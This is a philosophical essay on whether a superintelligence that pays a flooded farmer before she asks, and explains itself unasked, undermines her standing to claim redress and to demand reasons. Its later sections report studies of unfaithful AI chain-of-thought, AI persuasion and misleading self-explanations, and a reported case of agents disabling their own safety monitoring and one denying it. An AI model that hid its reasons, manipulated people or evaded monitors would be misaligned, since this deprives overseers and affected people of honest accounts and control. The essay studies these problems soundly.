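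The debate about prayer is more directly relevant to what Mara can know. The Howard-Snyders disagree about a woman whose chronic back pain vanished one morning, exactly when her husband's prayer group was praying for her. One of them thinks the couple can reasonably believe God healed her because the group asked. The other points out that the group had been praying for her every week for a year, and that God could have had many other reasons for healing her then. Mara has even less evidence than the couple, because she did not ask before the money came.

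Embry argues that people do not need to know which of their prayers God has answered, as long as they have reason to believe that he answers some. He imagines receiving a letter from a rich stranger who promises to help whenever possible, but only on request. The stranger will never write again. The recipient would have good reason to keep writing and to feel grateful in general, even without knowing which good luck came from the stranger. In the same way, Mara would not need to know why the superintelligence made each payment if she had good reason to think it generally honoured people's claims.

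She could not get that reason from payments that always arrived before she spoke. In the Book of Judges, Gideon asks God for a sign by requesting that dew fall on a fleece but not on the ground around it. As Cohoe observes, a wet fleece means very little unless someone has asked for it. Mara could, for example, ask the superintelligence to pay the next instalment in one-dollar coins. If it did, she would have some evidence that it was listening, but she would not learn whether it recognised her authority, because a donor eager to please her would also send the coins. If the coins arrived before she had asked, she would have no reason to take them as a reply.

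## The view that anticipation wears standing away

Suppose the superintelligence keeps paying Mara for ten years, always before she can ask. She may stop thinking of the money as something she could have asked for, and the superintelligence may never have thought of it that way. Several philosophers have described what people lose when they receive everything they need without claiming any of it. They mostly had charity, parents or governments in mind, and their accounts of the loss differ.

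### A kind world where nobody can complain

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, asks readers to imagine Nowheresville, whose people are as compassionate as human nature allows but have no rights. He then adds much of ordinary morality, except for anything that involves rights. The people can have duties, but only in the sense of things they must do. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it. When one runs a light and hits another car, he has broken the law, but the other driver has no complaint against him, because drivers there owe each other nothing. Servants can deserve rewards, and they are grateful when their masters give them. If no reward comes, they don't feel aggrieved, since the master never had to give one.

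Contracts and marriages are harder to include, because they seem to create debts between people. Feinberg includes them by supposing that everyone owes these obligations to God, or to a ruler under God. An unfaithful husband then wrongs God, not his wife. Feinberg thinks small children go through a stage of seeing things this way. A boy who has kicked his brother may happily apologise to his father but bitterly resent having to apologise to his brother, since that would mean accepting that his brother is someone he can wrong. A superintelligence might be like this boy if its makers had told it to compensate everyone it harmed. If Mara's money came late, it might think it owed its makers an apology and her nothing.

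Nobody in Nowheresville claims things as their own. People there may use force or trickery to get what they want, but it doesn't occur to them to insist that it is theirs. Only you, or someone acting for you, can claim your umbrella, though anyone can claim that it is yours. Feinberg argues that claiming gives rights their special importance because it lets people "look others in the eye" and feel that they are anyone's equal. He suggests that respecting a person may simply be thinking of him as a potential maker of claims.

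The word "potential" matters here, because Feinberg also concedes that someone can have a claim without ever making it, perhaps because she doesn't know she has it or thinks the courts are corrupt. By this standard Mara does not live in Nowheresville. If the 40,000 dollars had never come, the superintelligence would have wronged her, whereas a Nowheresvillian in her place would just have been unlucky. But the concession is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If having claims is enough, Mara loses nothing by being paid early, but if people draw their self-respect from actually making claims, she could keep all her rights and still lack a source of self-respect.

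### Whether criticism would be enough

Perhaps self-respect doesn't require claims. In *Claims and self-respect*, his course notes on human rights, Green (2007) points out that Nowheresvillians can still criticise each other. They lack the power to insist on a duty or waive it, but he asks why they would need that power to respect themselves. Later class notes from Pomona College give the example of Tracy, who dumps rubbish in someone's garden. A neighbour can criticise her just as well as the owner can, although only the owner can make a claim. Criticism and claims both put pressure on Tracy, but neither will keep the rubbish out by itself, so it is not obvious why making a claim should do more for the owner's self-respect than criticising her.

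One student answered that people who criticise are standing up for the rules, while people who claim are standing up for themselves. Another, in notes from an earlier Pomona College class, said that a Nowheresvillian whose toes you tread on can be angry that you hurt her, but cannot resent you for wronging her. These answers identify something that criticism lacks, but they don't show that self-respect depends on it. The notes also leave open whether resentment is a good thing to have, since Nietzsche thought it was not. Feinberg allows that some Nowheresvillians are proud of what they deserve. So claiming probably supports one kind of self-respect, which involves thinking that other people owe you things. A person without that kind could still respect herself for other reasons.

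She might find that harder if others around her had rights. According to another set of notes from Pomona College, lacking rights more clearly damages people's self-respect when they believe that someone else has them. Mara would be in this position if a superintelligence demanded water from the river to cool its computers and blamed farmers who took too much, but denied that she could demand anything in return.

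### A man who never treads on anyone's feet

Darwall's man, who avoids treading on other people's feet but thinks he answers to nobody for it, would fit in well in Nowheresville. Darwall compares a rule like his with the requirements of logic. People ought not to believe contradictions, but a stranger on a bus has no standing to demand that another passenger stop believing one. Two people working out a problem together do have that standing, but it comes from their joint project rather than from logic. The man thinks of treading on feet the way the passenger might think of believing a contradiction, as a mistake that is nobody else's business.

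As long as a superintelligence that meets every need makes no mistakes, it would be hard to tell whether it resembles this man. His attitude would show if he accidentally stepped on a woman's foot. He would presumably step off at once, watch more carefully where he was going and perhaps pay for a plaster. But he would see no reason to apologise, and if she shouted at him, he would treat it only as evidence that his boots were heavy.

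Suppose the superintelligence overlooks Mara's well, which the flood has filled with silt, and she writes to complain. If it is like the man, her letter is useful as an error report, and a sensor in the well would have been just as good. If it regards itself as answerable to her, it also owes her a response. The response might not be what she wants, since Darwall says that someone answerable may owe only consideration, not compliance. An agent that anticipated everything would never receive such a letter, so the people it looked after could go decades without finding out which kind it was.

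### Managing people instead of arguing with them

People who take the objective attitude to a machine manage it instead of resenting it. A superintelligence might take the same attitude to people. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* begins with how much people care about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent it much less. Sometimes the attitude is most of what a person gives or inflicts, as with good manners and deliberate rudeness. The 40,000 dollars would buy the same trees whoever sent it, but on this view Mara also has reason to care how the sender regards her.

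The objective attitude can include pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson says you can talk to a person you see this way, and even negotiate with him, but can only pretend to reason with him. People can adopt this attitude even towards ordinary adults, as a rest from the strains of involvement or out of curiosity. Humans cannot normally keep this up for long, he thinks, but a superintelligence might never find it a strain.

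However, it is possible to predict people without managing them. Married couples often know exactly what the other is going to say and still argue with each other. Suppose the superintelligence explains the flood to Mara in a letter, choosing every sentence for its likely effect on her, much as good teachers choose their examples. If she found a flaw in the explanation, the superintelligence would be managing her if it looked for a more soothing letter and reasoning with her if it reconsidered the flood. Strawson calls these two attitudes profoundly opposed but says they don't altogether exclude each other.

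### The daughter and the broccoli

A superintelligence could also wear away Mara's standing by being too helpful. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines a middle-aged daughter staying with her parents. When she was small, they could make her eat healthy food and consider only her welfare. Now it would be objectionable even to urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. Suppose her parents have allowed for how much her well-being depends on making her own choices and still conclude that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks that they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that even if they were right, they would be failing to recognise her authority to demand that they let her choose.

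He takes up a point from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argued in 2000 that the main problem with a paternalist is that she puts her judgment in place of the other person's. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a similar view. On his account, the paternalist also believes that her judgment is better than the other person's, at least on the matter at hand. She needn't use force. She may withhold information from someone for his own good, or bribe him to do what is good for him.

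A superintelligence might well do such things, for instance by not telling Mara about the risk of another flood because the news would upset her. Paying her the 40,000 dollars is less clearly paternalistic. Paternalists expect people to choose badly, whereas this superintelligence has predicted what Mara would choose and gone along with it. Similarly, a man who orders his wife a salad in a restaurant because he thinks she should eat less is a paternalist. If he orders her the fish because he knows she would have picked it, he isn't doubting her judgment. She may still be annoyed that he relied on his prediction instead of letting her choose. That complaint seems fair about dinner but is weaker about a debt, because a creditor who doesn't want the money can send it back.

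Consent would remove most of the remaining worry about paternalism, since Cholbi holds that people who agree to an intervention are not victims of paternalism. Mara could tell the superintelligence once to pay whatever it owes her without waiting to hear from her, like a standing order at a bank. If it replied that she didn't need to tell it because it already knew she would agree, it really would be substituting its judgment for hers.

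Even then, the wrong might be small. Cholbi thinks paternalism is a strong but not always decisive objection to an act. He weighs the benefit against how the act interferes with someone's agency. A friend who refuses your birthday presents to save you money interferes less than one who disables the adverts on your computer. This test would favour paying a hungry woman early without her permission, but not running her farm for her.

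### Declining to look inside

Darwall and Rawls both treat competence as a threshold, so they have to explain why differences above it should not count. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), the political philosopher Ian Carter defends an explanation based on what he calls opacity respect. Once someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, respecting her means treating her as opaque. Others should deal with her from the outside, as an agent, without measuring how well she reasons or how much self-control she has. They needn't pretend that everyone is equally capable. A polling official may know that some voters understand taxation much better than others, but he gives each of them one ballot paper without testing them.

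A superintelligence that predicted Mara closely might measure her in the way Carter forbids. It could work out that she had lost $40,000 worth of trees with little more than a price list. But to predict which explanation would satisfy her, or how many letters she would write before giving up, it would have to measure her persistence, her temper and how easily she believes people. She needs these capacities to press a demand, and the superintelligence would know how far each would take her.

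The obvious objection is that people assess each other constantly. Employers interview applicants, and most people consider whether someone can keep a secret before sharing one. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers a similar challenge by distinguishing two versions of his view. In the first, only the state owes people opacity respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to each other, but only for the most basic capacities of agents, while the state must also refrain from judging certain other capacities. An agent that can move a river through people's land seems more like a state than a neighbour, so both versions would probably restrict it. If it counted as a private party, the first version would let it study Mara as closely as it liked.

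This argument is a stronger objection to one way of making predictions than to paying early. The superintelligence could price the trees and send the money without analysing Mara's temperament. Its payments would then suit her less well, and she might have to write to say so.

### Whether the authority itself lapses

The view that anticipation wears standing away might mean literally that people's authority to make demands expires when they don't use it. The law has rules like this. For example, a creditor who waits too many years may lose the right to sue. But those rules apply to creditors who do nothing about an unpaid debt, whereas Mara has done nothing because she was paid.

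A closer comparison is *Benn v Hardinge* (1992), in which the English Court of Appeal refused to treat a right of way as abandoned even though nobody had used it for 175 years. The landowners had not needed it because they had another way to reach their land. Feinberg's concession leads to the same conclusion about claims in general. If having a claim means being in a position to make it, people do not lose that position by staying silent.

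The strongest support for the idea that authority could lapse comes from theories on which people's status depends on how others treat them. Carter thinks that societies do, and should, construct people's moral or political status. A society could presumably also remove a status it had constructed. If everybody, including Mara, stopped treating humans as able to make demands of the superintelligence, humans might lose that status. But Carter also thinks that a society should confer the status on everyone who has the minimum capacities. A society that withdrew it from people who still had those capacities would be making a moral mistake, and anyone who still remembered how to object could say so.

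On Darwall's theory, people could lose their authority only by losing second-personal competence. Settling their demands in advance seems very unlikely to cause that loss by itself. Mara, for example, would still make and answer demands with her neighbours, and probably with children who fought over toys.

### Whether the superintelligence recognises it

A more plausible charge is that Mara keeps her authority but the superintelligence ignores it. The scrupulous man supports this charge most directly, because he shows that an agent could behave perfectly towards people without recognising any authority in them. Strawson's contrast, the broccoli and opacity respect describe ways a well-meaning agent could make the same error. An agent as good at prediction as the superintelligence would probably find all of them tempting, because it wouldn't need to ask people what they want. People have to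 ask each other because they often can't guess, and in asking they treat the answer as the other person's to give.

Defenders of anticipation reply that none of this shows that meeting a claim early fails to recognise it. The brother who waits outside at ten to eight recognises his sister's claim by being there. They can even use Feinberg's account of respect to support their view. If respecting Mara means thinking of her as a potential maker of claims, then an agent that spends its time working out what she might claim seems to respect her a great deal.

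That goes too far. An airline that sets money aside for complaints also thinks of its passengers as people who might make claims, but it can plan for those claims as a fruit farmer plans for frost. Its forecast would be the same whether or not it thought the passengers were entitled to anything. So the charge applies to some superintelligences that pay early and not to others, and the payments might not show which, because a debtor and a donor could send identical sums. Mara would have better evidence if she could see what the superintelligence did when it was uncertain. If it asked her, it would at least be treating some things as hers to decide.

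### Whether she has any occasion to use it

If the superintelligence settles all of Mara's claims before she can make them, she has no occasion to make them. Feinberg explains why she could not make them anyway. He thinks people should insist on their rights when someone challenges those rights or doesn't acknowledge them enough, and that anyone who insists when nothing calls for it is a boor. If Mara went to an office to demand money that was already in her account, the staff would be right to find her tiresome.

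But all the occasions on Feinberg's list are unpleasant, and few people would want more of them. A woman who has never had to sue anyone does not usually feel that she has missed something. This seems a good enough answer for any single debt. Someone who thinks that claiming itself supports self-respect will find it less convincing over a lifetime, although even then people would lose one of several supports.

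The superintelligence would also leave some disputes open, because it can settle in advance only the claims it accepts. Feinberg notes that "having a claim" sometimes means having a case good enough to deserve a hearing, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Mara may believe that the flood ruined her well, while the superintelligence believes that the well was already silting up. She can then argue her case without being a boor.

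She can also make claims on other people, at least at first. Her neighbour's goats might get into her vegetables, or a builder might leave her roof unfinished. A superintelligence that wanted to save everyone trouble might start mending fences before the goats reached them. The more of life it looked after, the fewer wrongs people would do one another, and the less practice they would get in objecting.

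### Whether people forget how

The last charge is that people who never need to complain may lose the habit, and so may the courts and councils that hear complaints. Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, give a small example. A man feels anger rising and has to weigh it against the kind of father he wants to be. A system that reads his mood might remove or mask whatever was about to annoy him. His family would probably have a quieter evening, but he would lose a chance to learn something about himself. They also mention an Amazon patent for a voice assistant that would detect when its user was unwell or upset, with an illustration in which it offers a woman a recipe for chicken soup.

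Delacroix and Veale are more worried about what happens when such help is everywhere. People often start to question an accepted practice because something about it bothers them. If machines removed each source of friction before anyone felt it, people might never ask whether the arrangement was fair. Delacroix and Veale suggest that people could eventually lose the ability to judge its fairness. This is a conjecture, and they offer no measurements of such a loss, but it is plausible because the ability seems to need teaching. Darwall remarks in a footnote that adults can help children acquire standing by treating them as if they already had it. Mara grew up among people who argued with her, but her grandchildren might grow up with a superintelligence that never gave them cause to argue.

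Feinberg notes that tips began as gifts for especially good service, but by 1970 a New York cab driver regarded his tip as something he had coming, and would tell a passenger so. The opposite might happen in Mara's family. She knows that the 40,000 dollars is compensation. Her daughter may think of the yearly payments as what the superintelligence does, and her grandson may be grateful for its generosity. If the payments stopped, he would be disappointed, like a servant in Nowheresville whose master had forgotten his reward, but he would not know that the superintelligence had wronged him.

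Institutions can also lose know-how. The American legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that when the parties to a lawsuit settle, the court loses a chance to say what the law means. If a superintelligence settled every case before anyone filed it, judges would have no cases from which to work out what it owed people, and lawyers would find other jobs. A court might still have the legal power to halt the superintelligence's projects, but nobody who had ever used it.

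Losing a skill does little harm when something else has replaced it for good, as has happened with horse riding. The loss matters more if people would need the skill when the replacement breaks down, which is why ships' crews hold lifeboat drills. A superintelligence may make mistakes, or its values may turn out to be worse than they looked, and people who had forgotten how to object would be slow to notice the problem and even slower to act on it.

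A better reply is that the habit can survive if someone works to maintain it. Delacroix and Veale recommend systems that require users to check what the system has learned and to contribute regularly. Stump's father, who tries to enable his child to ask, suggests a similar policy. After paying Mara, the superintelligence could invite her to dispute the amount before human judges, which would give them cases to decide. But the dispute would take her an afternoon, and since she would already have the money, she might prefer to spend the time pruning her trees.

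## Whether reasons supplied in advance answer a demand for reasons

The superintelligence sent Mara a letter with the money, explaining why it had flooded her orchard. Suppose everything in the letter is true. If Mara then demands the superintelligence's reasons, it can reply that she already has them. Whether that is a good reply depends on why she wants them. She may only want to know what happened, or she may need to know the basis for the decision so she can challenge it. She may also want the superintelligence to acknowledge that it owes her an account.

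### Reasons that people can use

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanation because of what they cannot do without one. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes from arrest to execution without learning the charge. He could not avoid punishment by obeying rules he didn't know, or show that the court had made a mistake. She thinks he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid, and a superintelligence in charge of the local river would probably count as one.

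Reasons help people plan only if they come in advance. If Mara had known that the superintelligence diverts floods onto the lowest farmland, she might have planted her trees further up the hill. Her complaint would then be that the letter came too late, not that it came before she asked.

Unrequested reasons can also help people object. When American government agencies propose a new rule, they publish their reasons before inviting comments, because few people can say anything useful about a rule whose purpose they don't know. Vredenburgh also describes an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare fraud by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who could contest them once campaigners had publicised the method. Similarly, if Mara learns from the letter that the superintelligence relied on an old survey that leaves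 out her orchard, she can point out the omission.

Giving reasons only when people ask would favour those who already suspect something. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, a young American with bipolar disorder, for every one of a series of low-skilled jobs that used personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father.

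These are good arguments for sending the letter early. But Vredenburgh adds that if someone loses her benefits and has no way to appeal, an explanation cannot help her overturn the decision. Mara would need somewhere to send her objection, and someone there who could change next spring's flood plan.

### Objections that nobody has made yet

The superintelligence might also predict her objections and answer each one in the letter. It could then say that a hearing would only repeat what she had already read.

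*The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, gives some grounds for doubting that reasons supplied in advance answer a demand for reasons. Waldron complains that leading theories of law define courts by the binding decisions they make about how rules apply to people. A secret tribunal that never heard from anyone could satisfy that definition. He thinks anyone facing a serious loss imposed by the government should be able to present evidence and make arguments, and should hear reasons that respond to them. Applying a rule to a person is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has her own point of view and can explain herself.

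The superintelligence could answer that it has studied Mara's point of view more closely than any judge would. If hearings existed only to reach the right decision, a perfect predictor would not need to hold them. But any real predictor would sometimes miss things, and hearings are partly for finding out what nobody expected.

Even if a superintelligence perfectly predicts the argument Mara would make, though, she has not yet made it. She can still drop it because it seems unfair to her neighbours, or press a weaker argument that matters more to her. A barrister may know exactly what his client would say in the witness box, but he cannot give her evidence for her. A superintelligence that treated its prediction as her submission would make the same mistake as one that treated a debtor as released because it predicted that the creditor would release him.

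Waldron also thinks that arguments in court help to settle what the law is, since each side proposes a way of making sense of it. He admits that this makes it harder for people to know where they stand and plan their lives. A farmer might prefer a clear answer in March to taking part in a dispute that ends in October. It seems fair to skip the hearing for that reason when the claim is small and she agrees, but not to deny her a hearing she wants.

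### Who cuts the cake

The philosopher Rainer Forst thinks that having a say in how things are run matters to justice itself. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, Forst (2014) criticises philosophers who think about justice by imagining a mother dividing a cake. They ask how large each slice should be, but not who baked the cake or why the mother gets to divide it. Forst says that if a Leviathan handed out manna to hungry people, that might be a good thing, but it would have little to do with justice, because the people would receive goods without having any say.

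Forst bases justice on a right to justification: nobody may subject people to social or political arrangements that cannot be adequately justified to them. According to the review of his *The Right to Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the justification must be reciprocal, so nobody may make claims that she denies to others or claim to know their "true" interests better than they do. It must also be general, so that everyone relevantly affected could share the reasons. This resembles Darwall's condition of reasonable acceptance. But Forst also describes a positive side of the right, which is to be "an active agent of justification" for the basic arrangements of one's society.

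A good enough letter might show that the flood was justifiable to Mara, but it could not make her an active agent of justification. She would only be receiving reasons she had not asked for, from a being nobody can overrule.

Forst reports a reply from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks that people ultimately judge procedures by their results. She compares believing that a fair procedure guarantees a just outcome to a cook insisting that her pasta must be good because she has the best pasta machine. Nussbaum is right that a town could debate for weeks and still adopt a terrible flood plan, but the quality of a plan doesn't settle Forst's question of who had the authority to adopt it.

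But his argument is mainly about the basic structure of a society, so it doesn't follow that Mara must take part in every decision that affects her. She and her neighbours could agree on rules for flooding farmland and let the superintelligence apply them. A letter explaining how it had done so would then be a sensible way to give her its reasons, as long as she could dispute whether it had applied the rules correctly. If the superintelligence had written the rules itself, she would only learn from the letter what they were.

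### Reasons too complicated to follow

The superintelligence's full reasons might run to millions of pages about rainfall, soil and the habits of everyone in the town. Vredenburgh discusses a smaller version of this problem. People need explanations that are true and that they can understand, but simplifying an explanation tends to make it less accurate.

Vredenburgh's main solution is to explain the general rule rather than the whole calculation. Computer scientists sometimes build a simple model of a complicated algorithm, then check whether the two give the same outputs for new inputs. The superintelligence could tell Mara that it floods the land with the fewest homes, and chooses between equally empty fields by the cost of restoring them. This leaves out nearly all of the calculation, but Mara can test it. If the rule predicts which field was flooded in 48 of the last 50 floods, she has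 learned something true about how the superintelligence decides, and she can ask whether her orchard was one of the exceptions. If the rule fits only her orchard, she has what Vredenburgh calls a pseudo-explanation, which gives people the illusion of understanding.

Vredenburgh also thinks people should have free experts to help them. After Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. An expert who sees many cases can also find patterns that people can't see from their own case alone. She might notice that the superintelligence mostly floods the land of farmers who don't write letters.

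But human experts may not understand the superintelligence either. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, discuss people who approve a machine's recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it. Such a person can give no reason except that the AI said so, and Brand and Nannini think she is acting as an instrument of the system. An expert in that position would add nothing to the letter. She could still check the survey by walking through the orchard, even if she couldn't follow the whole calculation. Another machine could check more, though it might make the same mistakes if it had the same training.

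Brand and Nannini also deny that an AI itself could ever owe anyone reasons. They hold that moral duties require parties who could in principle change places, and that a machine, which does not worry about dying, could never take a human's place. This requirement seems too strong. A man can owe a pregnant woman an explanation for refusing her leave even though he could never be in her position. He only has to understand her position and why it gives her a claim.

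If no faithful simplification exists and no expert can help, the superintelligence might offer only an assurance that it had a good reason. Mara could have grounds to believe this assurance if the superintelligence had an excellent record. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) similarly proposes evaluating present automated systems by their outcomes, because she thinks the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from them. Patients already accept general anaesthetics on roughly this basis, although scientists don't fully understand how they work.

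But patients can usually refuse an anaesthetic, whereas Mara had no choice about the flood. A good record would also show only that the superintelligence usually decides well, not whether it decided well about her orchard, so she would have nothing specific to dispute. By assuring her, the superintelligence can at most acknowledge that she is owed an account, as a doctor might by admitting that he can't explain a diagnosis properly and offering to have a colleague look at it.

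Vredenburgh thinks that when the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm, the right to explanation rules out methods so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to conform to the rules. The superintelligence might then have to use a flood plan it could explain in place of a slightly better one it couldn't. That is easy to accept if the explainable plan loses a few more trees, but it would be hard to insist on that plan if several more people would die. Mara may then have to settle for a simplified explanation of the better plan and an admission that it is rough.

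### Explanations chosen to end the questions

Suppose the superintelligence could send Mara any of a hundred accurate letters, each stressing different facts, and it sends the one she is least likely to answer. She reads it and has no further questions. A good explanation often leaves people with no questions too, so her satisfaction does not show whether the superintelligence has justified its decision or only managed her, as Strawson's objective attitude would allow.

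The difference is how it chose what to include. Perhaps it could have sent the water into an empty gravel pit for another 2 million dollars. That fact bears on whether it was right to flood the orchard, so an agent trying to justify itself would include it even if it made Mara more likely to object, while one trying to manage her would mention it only if she were going to find out anyway.

Comparing Mara's letter with her neighbours' letters would help. If the superintelligence tells Mara that it wanted to protect the school and tells the man next door that it wanted to protect the church, because each will like that reason best, it may not have given either of them the reason it acted on. Forst's requirement of generality would count against this, since people cannot share reasons that differ from house to house. Some tailoring is harmless. A doctor can describe a tumour differently to a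 child and to a surgeon, as long as the descriptions are consistent. MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a notice about a paper by Seth Lazar, reports his argument that people must widely be able to know about governing power and challenge it if need be. Private letters would not meet that requirement even if each was accurate, because nobody could compare them.

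Forst cannot treat people's agreement as proof that they have received a proper justification. Bajaj and Rossi (2018) point out in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification* that he takes from the Frankfurt School, a tradition of social criticism, the idea that ideology can distort the arguments people use to justify power. People may sincerely accept a bad reason, especially if they have heard no others.

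Giving the explanation early makes this worse, because it can affect which question Mara asks. If the letter opens with the number of people saved, she may never wonder why the new channel begins where it does. The superintelligence could reduce this problem by sending its records with the letter and inviting her to have someone else read them.

AI systems are already good at changing people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given better instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to each person had little effect compared with supplying a lot of facts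 and evidence.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, found that tailoring mattered more. In its experiment, 900 people debated either a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive in about 64 per cent of the debates that were not a draw. Today's models are much more capable than those in either experiment. So if a superintelligence convinces Mara that it was right, her agreement is weak evidence that it was.

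### Whether models give their real reasons

An agent can also be wrong about its own reasons, or conceal them. Researchers can test this more easily in language models than in people, because they can ask the same model a question twice and change one detail. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against assuming that this text describes the computation that produced the answer. A medical model might write a sensible justification for its recommendation without mentioning that it relied on a spurious correlation.

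*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint, for example, attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was higher for the stolen-key hint than for the professor hint.

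The figures depend heavily on the method. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. In a rougher count of keywords, he found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers to the user. One model mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Mara's letter corresponds to the answer, so the superintelligence's private reasoning might mention the gravel pit even if the letter did not.

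Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more encouraging result by testing whether explanations help others to predict what a model will do. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each decision in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

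(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

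However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either let a car go straight on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car go straight on, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. Anyone who saw only the first decision would have found the principle respectable. Mara could be misled in the same way if she knows only about her own orchard.

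Training may be part of the cause. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that developers reward models for reasons that human evaluators find good, so it is no surprise if models become good at producing acceptable reasons whatever happened inside them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

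At least one agent has also given a false account of its own conduct. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them then told the human programmer that it had not done so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

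A superintelligence might understand its own reasons much better than these models do, but it might also be much better at hiding them. Either way, Mara would need evidence from outside the letter, such as other floods, the original records or an examiner the superintelligence did not choose.

### What European law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but they generally have to ask for one. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision a machine has made about them. As late as 2023, Taylor described it as controversial whether this amounted to a right to explanation.

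The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court also linked the explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision.

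The other main right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It lets people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They must request it from the organisation using the system, not from the machine. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of high risk, so it is unclear whether people can already rely on it or must wait until the later date.

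Neither right would clearly help Mara. The superintelligence may have chosen her field without using any personal data, and Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure, including the water supply.

Kyle Behm's case illustrates a drawback of making people ask, but asking also lets them say what they want explained. The GDPR partly combines the two approaches. Companies must tell people about this kind of automated decision-making and its general logic without being asked. They must also explain how they applied it to a particular person when that person requests it, even if the person has already received the general information. If the superintelligence were under the same duties, it could send Mara its letter as early as it liked, but it would still have to answer when she asked about the gravel pit.

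## Whether redress must be claimed by the person wronged

Mara can ask about the gravel pit however early the letter arrives, but she can hardly demand 40,000 dollars she already has. Whether the superintelligence should have waited for her to claim the money depends on what rights a person gains when she is wronged. Legal theorists disagree about this in tort law, the part of private law that covers careless injuries, trespass, libel and similar wrongs. Corrective-justice theorists think the wrongdoer has a duty to repair the harm as soon as he has caused it. Civil-recourse theorists think the victim gains a power to demand repair, which she is free not to use.

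### A duty that begins with the wrong

Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, defends the duty with an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A father has promised to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students gets into serious trouble and he spends the day helping. He was right to help, but he should still take the children tomorrow or on the next sunny day, even if he makes no new promise. His obligation to go today ended when the day did, but one of the reasons for it was to spare the children disappointment, and he can still act on that reason.

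According to what Gardner calls the continuity thesis, once you have injured someone, your reasons not to injure her become reasons to repair as much of the harm as you still can. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the thesis against later critics.

On this view, the person wronged does not have to claim redress. If the father waited for the children to complain, he would be letting them down again. Mara's livelihood was a reason not to flood her orchard, and as soon as the orchard was flooded, her livelihood was a reason to compensate her for the loss. An agent that pays her at once therefore does what it should.

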